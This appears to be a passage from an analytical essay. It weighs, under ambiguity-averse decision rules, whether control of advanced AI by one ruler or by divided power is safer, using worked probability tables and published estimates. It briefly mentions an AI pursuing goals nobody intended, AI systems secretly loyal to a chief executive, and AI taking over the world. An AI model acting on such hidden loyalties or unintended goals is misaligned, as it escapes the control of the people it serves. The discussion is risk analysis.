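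The record offers only a weak test of this. Jones and Olken considered Lord Acton's claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which suggests that leaders perform worse the longer they hold office. If so, economic growth should recover more after a long-serving leader dies. They found neither this pattern nor its reverse. They also cite a study in which property and contract rights tended to improve the longer an autocrat had ruled, which fits the optimistic view slightly better. But rulers who respect such rights may simply last longer, and no past autocrat has been secure in the sense the argument requires.

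The claim about information has a serious counterexample in China's Great Leap Forward. Officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain as if the surplus were real, and tens of millions of people starved. Bad information was part of the cause, but in 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao that the policy was failing. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the famine got worse. A ruler can always tell an AI adviser to be more agreeable or stop asking it certain questions. He would know he was doing this, which might embarrass some rulers, but Mao also knew he was dismissing Peng.

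Critics also doubt that comfort improves people. Much moral growth comes from hardship, failure and the need to get along with others, and a ruler could avoid all of these forever. One critic imagines giving unlimited power to a three-year-old who never faces a difficulty unless he asks for one. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself, and an adult ruler might not either. The ruler could just as easily spend centuries on entertainment, or adopt a strange ideology early on and ask his AI to protect it from doubt. People who are rich and safe still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might also want to control what people say and believe.

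Rulers aren't a random sample of people, which weakens the optimists' answer that a ruler doesn't need to grow if most people already wish others more good than harm. If 1% of people are cruel enough to be terrible rulers, and they are ten times as likely as anyone else to win a contest for absolute power, the chance that the winner is one of them is about 9%. If they are fifty times as likely to win, the chance is about 34%. To bring *p* down to 0.45, the bottom of the range in the running example, they would have to be about 120 times as likely.

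So selection for cruelty alone probably can't justify the low end of the range. The low end is much easier to justify if "bad values" include indifference, fanaticism or a wish for worship, which are far more common than sadism. If 10% of people would make terrible rulers, they would need to be only 11 times as likely to win as everyone else. Much of the disagreement about *p* may be about which values are bad enough to ruin the future.

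The pessimistic and optimistic arguments can both be partly right. If rulers no longer need anyone, those with bad values will do more harm than their predecessors, which affects the −100 in the running example. If security and good advice improve people, rulers are less likely to have bad values, which affects *p*. Both changes would make the future depend more on the ruler's values, so the record of results would become an even poorer guide.

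### Updating a set of probabilities

A chooser with a single probability that a ruler has good values updates it by Bayes's rule. She converts it to odds and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the ruler has good values than if he has bad ones. A chooser with a set of probabilities usually updates each one this way.

The background check described earlier, with its likelihood ratio of 3, narrowed the range for *p* because the chooser knew what the evidence meant. With most historical evidence she doesn't. Suppose a candidate has already governed a country, and she wants to learn from its economy. There are two theories she considers reasonable:

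| | Fast growth under a good ruler | Fast growth under a bad ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Good rulers manage economies better | 60% | 40% |
| Ruthless rulers push projects through | 40% | 50% |

If the economy grew fast, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 on one theory and 0.8 on the other. Applying the lower ratio to the bottom of her range and the higher ratio to the top gives a range of 0.40 to 0.97. If the economy grew slowly, the same method gives 0.35 to 0.96. Both ranges are wider than her original range, so she ends up less certain whether growth was fast or slow. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Under maxmin expected utility, the ruler's value falls from −10 to −21 after fast growth and to −29 after slow growth.

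She could reasonably refuse to use such evidence, but if she discards everything whose meaning is unclear, little of the historical record remains.

Someone who begins with every probability from 0 to 1 has the opposite problem. Each probability strictly between 0 and 1 moves when she updates, but others always lie closer to each end, so the range stays the same. She can't learn anything from a finite amount of evidence of this kind, however strong it is.

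Evidence about past rulers also can't show whether their behaviour is relevant to rulers with advanced AI. Two probability assignments can agree about every ruler in history but disagree about rulers with advanced AI. Both assign the same probability to the historical record, so no new historical evidence can favour one over the other. The chooser has to judge the record's relevance by argument, using considerations such as need, security and selection.

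### How wide a range the record leaves

Let *f* be the share of comparable past rulers who had good values, and suppose the chooser gives a weight of at least *w* to the possibility that an AI-empowered ruler is like them. If he isn't, his chance of having good values could, for all she knows, be anything from 0 to 1. Her range for *p*, his overall chance of having good values, then runs from *wf* to *wf* + (1 − *w*).

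The width of the range is 1 − *w*. It doesn't depend on *f* or on the number of rulers in the record. These are some of the results:

| Share of past rulers with good values (*f*) | Minimum weight on the record (*w*) | Range for *p* | Ruler's lowest value | Ruler's value at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 44 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.95 | −10 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 12 | 32 |
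| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.85 | −30 | 20 |
| Somewhere from 0.33 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.80 | −67 | −3 |

If the range for divided power doesn't change, its lowest value is 20 and its midpoint is 36. The ruler does better on both only in the top row. The second row has the same range as the running example, which favors the ruler because it fits the belief that nine out of ten comparable rulers had good values. The last row uses two of the shares that fit the historian's finding, and it probably reflects the evidence best of the five rows.

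If the record has a weight of 0.5, even a chooser who is neutral about ambiguity and decides by midpoints should pick the ruler only if more than 86% of past rulers had good values. If the weight is below 0.36, she should pick divided power even if all of them did, because the midpoint moves towards one half as the record becomes less relevant.

The same doubts apply to divided power. Democracies have a steadier record than autocracies, but this is doubtful evidence for *q*, the chance that divided power holds, because politicians in a democracy share one army, one police force and one set of courts, which can override any of them. Parties with AI-based power that nobody can override would be more like rival states, whose record includes two world wars. By the same formula, the running example's range of 0.5 to 0.9 for *q* requires a weight of 0.6 on a record in which divided power held 83%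 of the time, and nobody has established such a record.

If history were irrelevant to both arrangements, the chooser would be back in total ignorance. In that case, if divided power can also end at −100, α-maxmin ranks the ruler higher at any α below 1. If a breakdown of divided power is never worse than −20, α-maxmin ranks divided power higher at any α above one third, so even someone who mildly liked ambiguity would choose it.

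History gives some support to the large gap between good and bad rulers, but it doesn't justify precise endpoints for either range. It is particularly hard to use history to argue for a single ruler. Maxmin expected utility requires the lowest reasonable value of *p* to be above 0.6. To reach that, the chooser would have to defend both a weight of, say, 0.8 on the past and the claim that more than three quarters of comparable rulers had good values.

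## Arguments and estimates about rulers with advanced AI

History leaves the ranges wide, so narrowing them requires arguing from what advanced AI would change. Several people have tried, and a few have given numerical estimates. These estimates are all personal judgements, because nobody has a frequency or a tested model to base them on.

### The case that many holders are worse than one

Some people who worry about AI think a single ruler would be bad, but less dangerous than many people holding powerful AI. One advocate of this view guesses that the people most likely to gain control have a 1% to 10% chance of producing a truly horrible outcome, and a 90% to 99% chance of producing a good or very good one. The advocate calls these figures very uncertain and bases them partly on the argument that secure power improves rulers.

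A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, so a balance among people with rifles can last. AI that can design new weapons and better AI might let its owner start with a modest tool and eventually overwhelm everyone else. No stable balance could then form, because the weapons would keep changing. If whoever strikes first wins outright, the least scrupulous owners have the advantage. The threat of retaliation might keep the peace for a while, but it would weaken as new weapons appeared and people spread into space.

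Preventing this would require close surveillance. As factories and data centres became smaller and cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more of them in more detail, and whoever ran the inspections would hold much of the power that the arrangement was supposed to divide. The same problem arises if one party keeps stronger AI than the rest to police them. One idea, not yet put into practice, is for many parties to run the surveillance jointly, using encryption and AI systems that answer questions about security but reveal nothing else.

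The advocate also worries that someone will build a very powerful AI system that pursues goals nobody intended, which becomes more likely as more people build such systems. Without this danger, the advocate would be undecided between concentrating AI and spreading it. The danger has little to do with the holders' values, since it would lower *q*, the chance that divided power holds, even if every holder meant well.

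### Whether AI weapons favour attack

Opponents of concentration reply that what it takes to threaten the whole world keeps changing, because the rest of the world has AI too. If someone designs a virus in a basement, other people's AI can design a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a government's AI can block a cyberattack. Larger weapons usually need larger facilities, which are easier to find. These opponents also see no clear historical trend towards small groups being able to destroy everyone. Building a nuclear weapon still takes a state, and powerful states could kill huge numbers of people long before nuclear weapons existed, as the Mongols did.

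The weak point in this reply is that defences have to work against every kind of attack, and a single failure could end divided power. Suppose there are ten such kinds of attack, and the chance that defences hold against each is between 0.90 and 0.99. If the ten chances are independent, the probability that defences hold against all of them is between 0.35 and 0.90, and divided power in the running example is worth between 8 and 52. But a common cause, such as whether defenders have more computing power than attackers, might determine all ten outcomes. The range for *q* then stays at 0.90 to 0.99, and divided power is worth between 52 and 59.

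Time has a similar effect. If divided power has the same small chance of breaking down every year, the chance that it lasts depends heavily on how long the future is:

| Chance of breakdown each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Advocates of concentration say that any accident or betrayal that can happen will eventually happen. This is true if the yearly chance stays constant, but that chance might fall if people ran out of new weapons to invent. A late breakdown is also less bad than an early one, because people would have had centuries of tolerable life and time to find a better arrangement. The running example gives every breakdown a value of −20, regardless of when it happens.

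Opponents of concentration also say that the danger from rulers is more certain than the danger from weapons, since the powerful have mistreated the powerless many times but nobody has seen an unstoppable weapon built in a basement. This is a good reason to prefer divided power if "more certain" means more probable, but if it means only that people know the odds better, it gives someone who is averse to ambiguity a reason to prefer the ruler.

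### Where the two sides agree

The dispute concerns only AI that could create superweapons, quickly build better AI, or take over the world. The advocate of concentration favours wide access to weaker AI, perhaps including the next generation of models that anyone can download. Both sides would prefer that nobody built AI powerful enough to do these things, or that it acted on good values of its own instead of obeying its owner. They disagree about what to do if neither is possible.

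The advocate also accepts that a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person, because a single cruel member would have less influence, and that it would be better still if the group answered to the public. Such a group still counts as a single ruler as defined here.

There may also be a middle way. AI companies already sell most people access to capable systems while refusing some dangerous requests. A society could keep this model if nobody, including the company, hackers and the head of state, could seize the system, and if the public chose the restrictions. Ordinary people could then use powerful AI but not make weapons with it. Much would depend on who could change the restrictions.

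### Which disagreement decides the ranking

Neither side uses a formal model, and the opponents of concentration give no numbers. In the table below, *p* is again the chance that the ruler has good values. Only the range of 0.90 to 0.99 comes from the debate, and the other ranges are invented to represent the positions. The values shown are the lowest in each range, as maxmin expected utility requires.

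| Belief | *p* | *q* | Single ruler | Divided power, breakdown worth −20 | Divided power, breakdown worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers mostly good, weapons favour attack | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 80 | −12 | −84 |
| Rulers mostly good, weapons favour defence | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 80 | 28 | −4 |
| Rulers often bad, weapons favour attack | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 | −80 | −12 | −84 |
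| Rulers often bad, weapons favour defence | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.95 | −80 | 28 | −4 |

A chooser's view of rulers determines her choice in almost every case. If she thinks rulers are mostly good, she picks the ruler whatever she believes about weapons. If she thinks they are often bad, she picks divided power, unless she also believes that weapons favour attack and that a breakdown is worth −100. Even then, the ruler leads by only 4 points. If the lowest reasonable value of *p* is above 0.8, the ruler is worth more than 60, the most that divided power can be worth, so a chooser who accepts the advocate's range doesn't need to consider weapons.

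This result assumes that a bad ruler is worth −100. The advocate's 1% to 10% refers to something much worse, such as a sadist with unlimited power. If that outcome is worth −1,000, the ruler's expected value ranges from −10 to 89, almost the same range as in the original running example, and divided power is again the better choice because its value of 20 exceeds the ruler's lowest expected value of −10. With a 10% chance of a horrible ruler, divided power ranks higher whenever the horrible outcome is worth less than −700. The choice therefore depends on how bad that outcome is, which the advocate's estimate doesn't include.

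A sadist could also win power after a breakdown. Suppose some breakdowns under divided power lead to the same −1,000 instead of −20. With *q* at its original low of 0.5, divided power remains better than the ruler only if the chance of that outcome is below about 3%. The advocate would say the chance is higher, because violent struggles favour cruel people.

If divided power breaks down, the result might just be that someone takes charge later. If that person is no worse than the ruler people could choose today, and the struggle does no other damage, trying divided power first is better whenever a ruler is worth less than 60, because it offers some chance of 60 and otherwise ends with a ruler who is no worse. The case for choosing a ruler now therefore depends on the eventual victor being worse or the struggle being destructive. If the victor has only a 0.2 chance of good values, he is worth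 −60, and divided power still beats a ruler worth −10 if its chance of holding is above 0.42.

### Fewer moral views in power

A ruler can mean well and still be wrong about what makes a future good. Forethought argues that some people are too hopeful about solving this problem with advisers far more intelligent than any human. It was surprised by how many readers of its essay's drafts thought that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future, since a kind ruler could ask such advisers what is right and then do it.

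People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A society that already had plenty of all three would have to decide what to use them for. A future designed for the greatest pleasure might be very different from one designed to satisfy people's preferences, and supporters of each might see little value in the other. More reflection might not bring them together, since small differences in their views now could become large ones as they reason further.

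A ruler who learned objective moral truths, if there are any, might also not want to act on them, because according to Forethought they would probably strike most people as strange. If there are none, a ruler's conclusions depend on where he started and how he chose to reflect, and there is little reason to expect other people to reach the same ones. Great wealth would not necessarily make him generous either. Forethought calculates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, as Forethought acknowledges, because none of those billionaires was as rich or as secure as a permanent ruler would be.

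The moral trade discussed earlier could make up for some of these mistakes, but only if someone with better views also holds power. That becomes less likely as fewer people hold power, and a single mistaken ruler would have nobody to trade with.

This argument lowers the value of a good ruler without changing the chance of getting one. Suppose a well-meaning ruler is worth 100 if he holds the right moral view and 30 if he doesn't. If he has a one in ten chance of holding it, he is worth 37 on average. Even with the advocate's 90% to 99% chance of good values, and a bad ruler at −100, a single ruler is then worth only 23 to 36. Divided power is worth 20 to 52, so the ruler is slightly better at the low end but worse at the midpoint. But if threats or stubborn disagreement in bargaining lower the value of a successful division of power from 60 to 40, divided power is worth only 10 to 34, and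 the ruler is better at both the low end and the midpoint.

William MacAskill's own best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5% to 10% of what it could be. He gives this estimate in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, written with Fin Moorhouse. It isn't the probability of a good outcome. It also covers every way the future might go, so it doesn't show whether a single ruler would be better or worse than divided power.

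MacAskill's low figure and the advocate's 90% to 99% could both be right. The advocate counts a future as good if the people living in it approve of it and thoughtful people today would too. A comfortable society that everyone likes would pass that test even if it achieved only a small part of what was possible. Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists may come from differences in what they count as good.

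### The case for making concentration a priority

Someone can treat concentrated power as an urgent problem without estimating how a ruler would behave. 80,000 Hours lists it among the world's most pressing problems. It gives no overall probability that it will happen and says only that the chance is high enough to be very concerning. In its profile, 80,000 Hours relies heavily on the ordinary intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong, and calls its more specific arguments about tyranny and missed opportunities "more brittle".

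The profile also considers how concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers, and if only one party had dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons. But the profile says that regulation and cooperation between countries might reduce these dangers too, and that the *process* of concentrating power could increase them, because rivals who feared losing everything would take bigger risks. It concludes that the overall effect on other risks from AI is unclear.

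The running example leaves out that process because it compares only the final arrangements. Suppose an attempt to install a ruler has a 20% chance of starting a war worth −100. The lowest value on the advocate's estimate then drops from 80 to 44, which reduces its lead over divided power's original 20 from 60 to 24.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she is sceptical of claims that any arrangement will last forever, because things may change in ways nobody has thought of. But she thinks extreme concentration would be bad even if it lasted only ten or a hundred years. In the running example, an even chance that society returns to divided power before much harm is done would raise the ruler's lowest value from −10 to 5. Divided power would still be ahead, but by 15 points instead of 30.

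Hadshar is also unsure how power is most likely to become concentrated. Someone might seize a government, a few companies might become overwhelmingly rich, or people might lose the ability to understand what is happening in time to object. She expects some combination of these to be the most dangerous. If she had to choose one area to work on, she would improve people's ability to understand events, because this helps against all three.

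Some safeguards might only replace one unknown ruler with another, which achieves nothing for an ambiguity-averse person. For example, auditing AI systems for secret loyalty to a company's chief executive makes it harder for the executive to seize power, but it may also weaken the company as a check on the government. Government oversight of AI companies has the opposite problem. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether people should trust companies or governments more.

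Hadshar's argument for working on the problem depends less on how likely it is than on how neglected it is. The profile counts only a few dozen people working on the risk of extreme concentration of power through AI. Hadshar says that even if the problem were a hundredth as important as preventing extinction, additional work on it could still be competitive. This argument requires only a rough lower bound on the danger, which is easier to defend than a full estimate, but it also requires the work to help on balance. The profile warns that publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and it recommends measures that are hard for them to misuse, such as transparency rules.

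### An AI objective that favours spreading power

People could give AI systems a goal that favours spreading power, instead of choosing who should control AI. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such a goal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. An AI system can pursue it without knowing what anyone wants.

The system starts with one person and all the goals she might have. For each goal it calculates *C*, the probability that she will attain it, reduced if success would come late. Her power, measured in bits, is

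*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1, but consider 2 a natural choice. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible outcomes, each of which she could attain only half the time, has none. The square therefore rewards reliable control.

To combine people, the system calculates

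*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum runs over everyone and a higher ξ gives more weight to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and ten people have 10 bits between them. If one person has all 10 bits, *P* is −3.17. If each has 1 bit, *P* is −2.32, which is better. Making the powerful person even more powerful would hardly help, since *P* would stay at −3.17 even if he could do anything at all. Heitzig and Potham build this in deliberately by requiring that adding an all-powerful person should leave the total unchanged.

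The last step combines different times and possible futures. With a single period and the remaining parameters set to 1, it reduces to

*L* = −log₂ E[2^(−*P*)]

Suppose *P* has an even chance of being 0 or −4. Its average is −2, but *L* is about −3.1, so the system would prefer a guaranteed *P* of −3 to the gamble. The formula has the same shape as the exponential version of the smooth ambiguity model, but the system applies it to ordinary probabilities from a given model of the world. Heitzig and Potham therefore call their objective "inequality- and risk-averse", and it is not ambiguity-averse in the sense used here. A designer could make it ambiguity-averse by giving the system several models of the world and having it put extra weight on those in which people have the least power.

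The objective doesn't require judging whether a ruler is good, but his values remain uncertain. To calculate what an ordinary person can achieve, the system must predict what everyone else will do, including any ruler, by averaging over the goals they might have. Suppose there are eight things that a person might want. A good ruler would let her attain any of them, and a bad ruler would let her attain none. Ignoring delay, *C* is then *p*, the chance that the ruler is good. Her power is 2.85 bits if *p* is 0.95 but only 0.70 bits if *p* is 0.45. Averaging over goals gives a single value of *p*, and if the average weights all goals equally, it is open to Sunstein's objection that ignorance doesn't make possibilities equally likely.

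### Whether a stated estimate removes ambiguity

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI might lead to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence, but deliberately give no probability of extinction. They insist that evidence for one step in a chain of events does not automatically support the whole chain. A permanent tyranny also requires several steps, since someone must gain control, keep it and use it badly. If the chance of each step, given the ones before, is between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of all three is between about 0.03 and 0.34. The top of that range is nearly thirteen times the bottom, so dividing the question into steps can reveal more ambiguity than a single guess would suggest.

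However, people who refuse to estimate still have to choose, and under total ignorance maxmin expected utility can rank their options equally. Critics can at least check an estimate. For example, someone who puts the chance of a horrible ruler at 5% and the value of that outcome at −10,000 should not want a ruler, since a ruler's expected value would be −405 even if every other ruler were worth 100.

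An estimate is direct evidence of what one person thinks. The advocate's range of 1% to 10% could mean that no probability outside it is reasonable, which would leave little ambiguity. It could also mean only that the advocate's best guess lies within it. The second reading fits better with the advocate's warning that hardly anyone has studied what people would do with unlimited power. Such estimates can also change a lot. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future below 1% of what it could be, raised this to nearly 10% after seeing some of the arguments in the essay, and lowered it slightly after studying them more closely. These revisions suggest that new arguments could change his estimate a lot again.

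Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a group of advisers put the chance of a bad ruler at 5% and the other half put it at 60%, the average is 32.5%, the same as if they had all said 32.5%. A follower of Savage who adopts the average treats the two cases alike, while an ambiguity-averse person might be much more cautious when the advisers disagree.

Forecasters can usually earn trust by being right about similar events, but nobody can build a record on permanent rulers. A chooser therefore has to decide how far to rely on the advocate's estimate, much as she had to decide how relevant the historical record was. Suppose she gives the estimate a weight of one half and allows any probability for the other half. Her range for *p* is then 0.45 to 0.995, and the ruler's lowest value is −10, as in the original running example. She would have to give the estimate a weight of more than two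 thirds for the ruler's lowest value to exceed divided power's, which is 20. The estimate can't justify that much trust, so she would need independent evidence that its author can predict how people behave when nobody can stop them.
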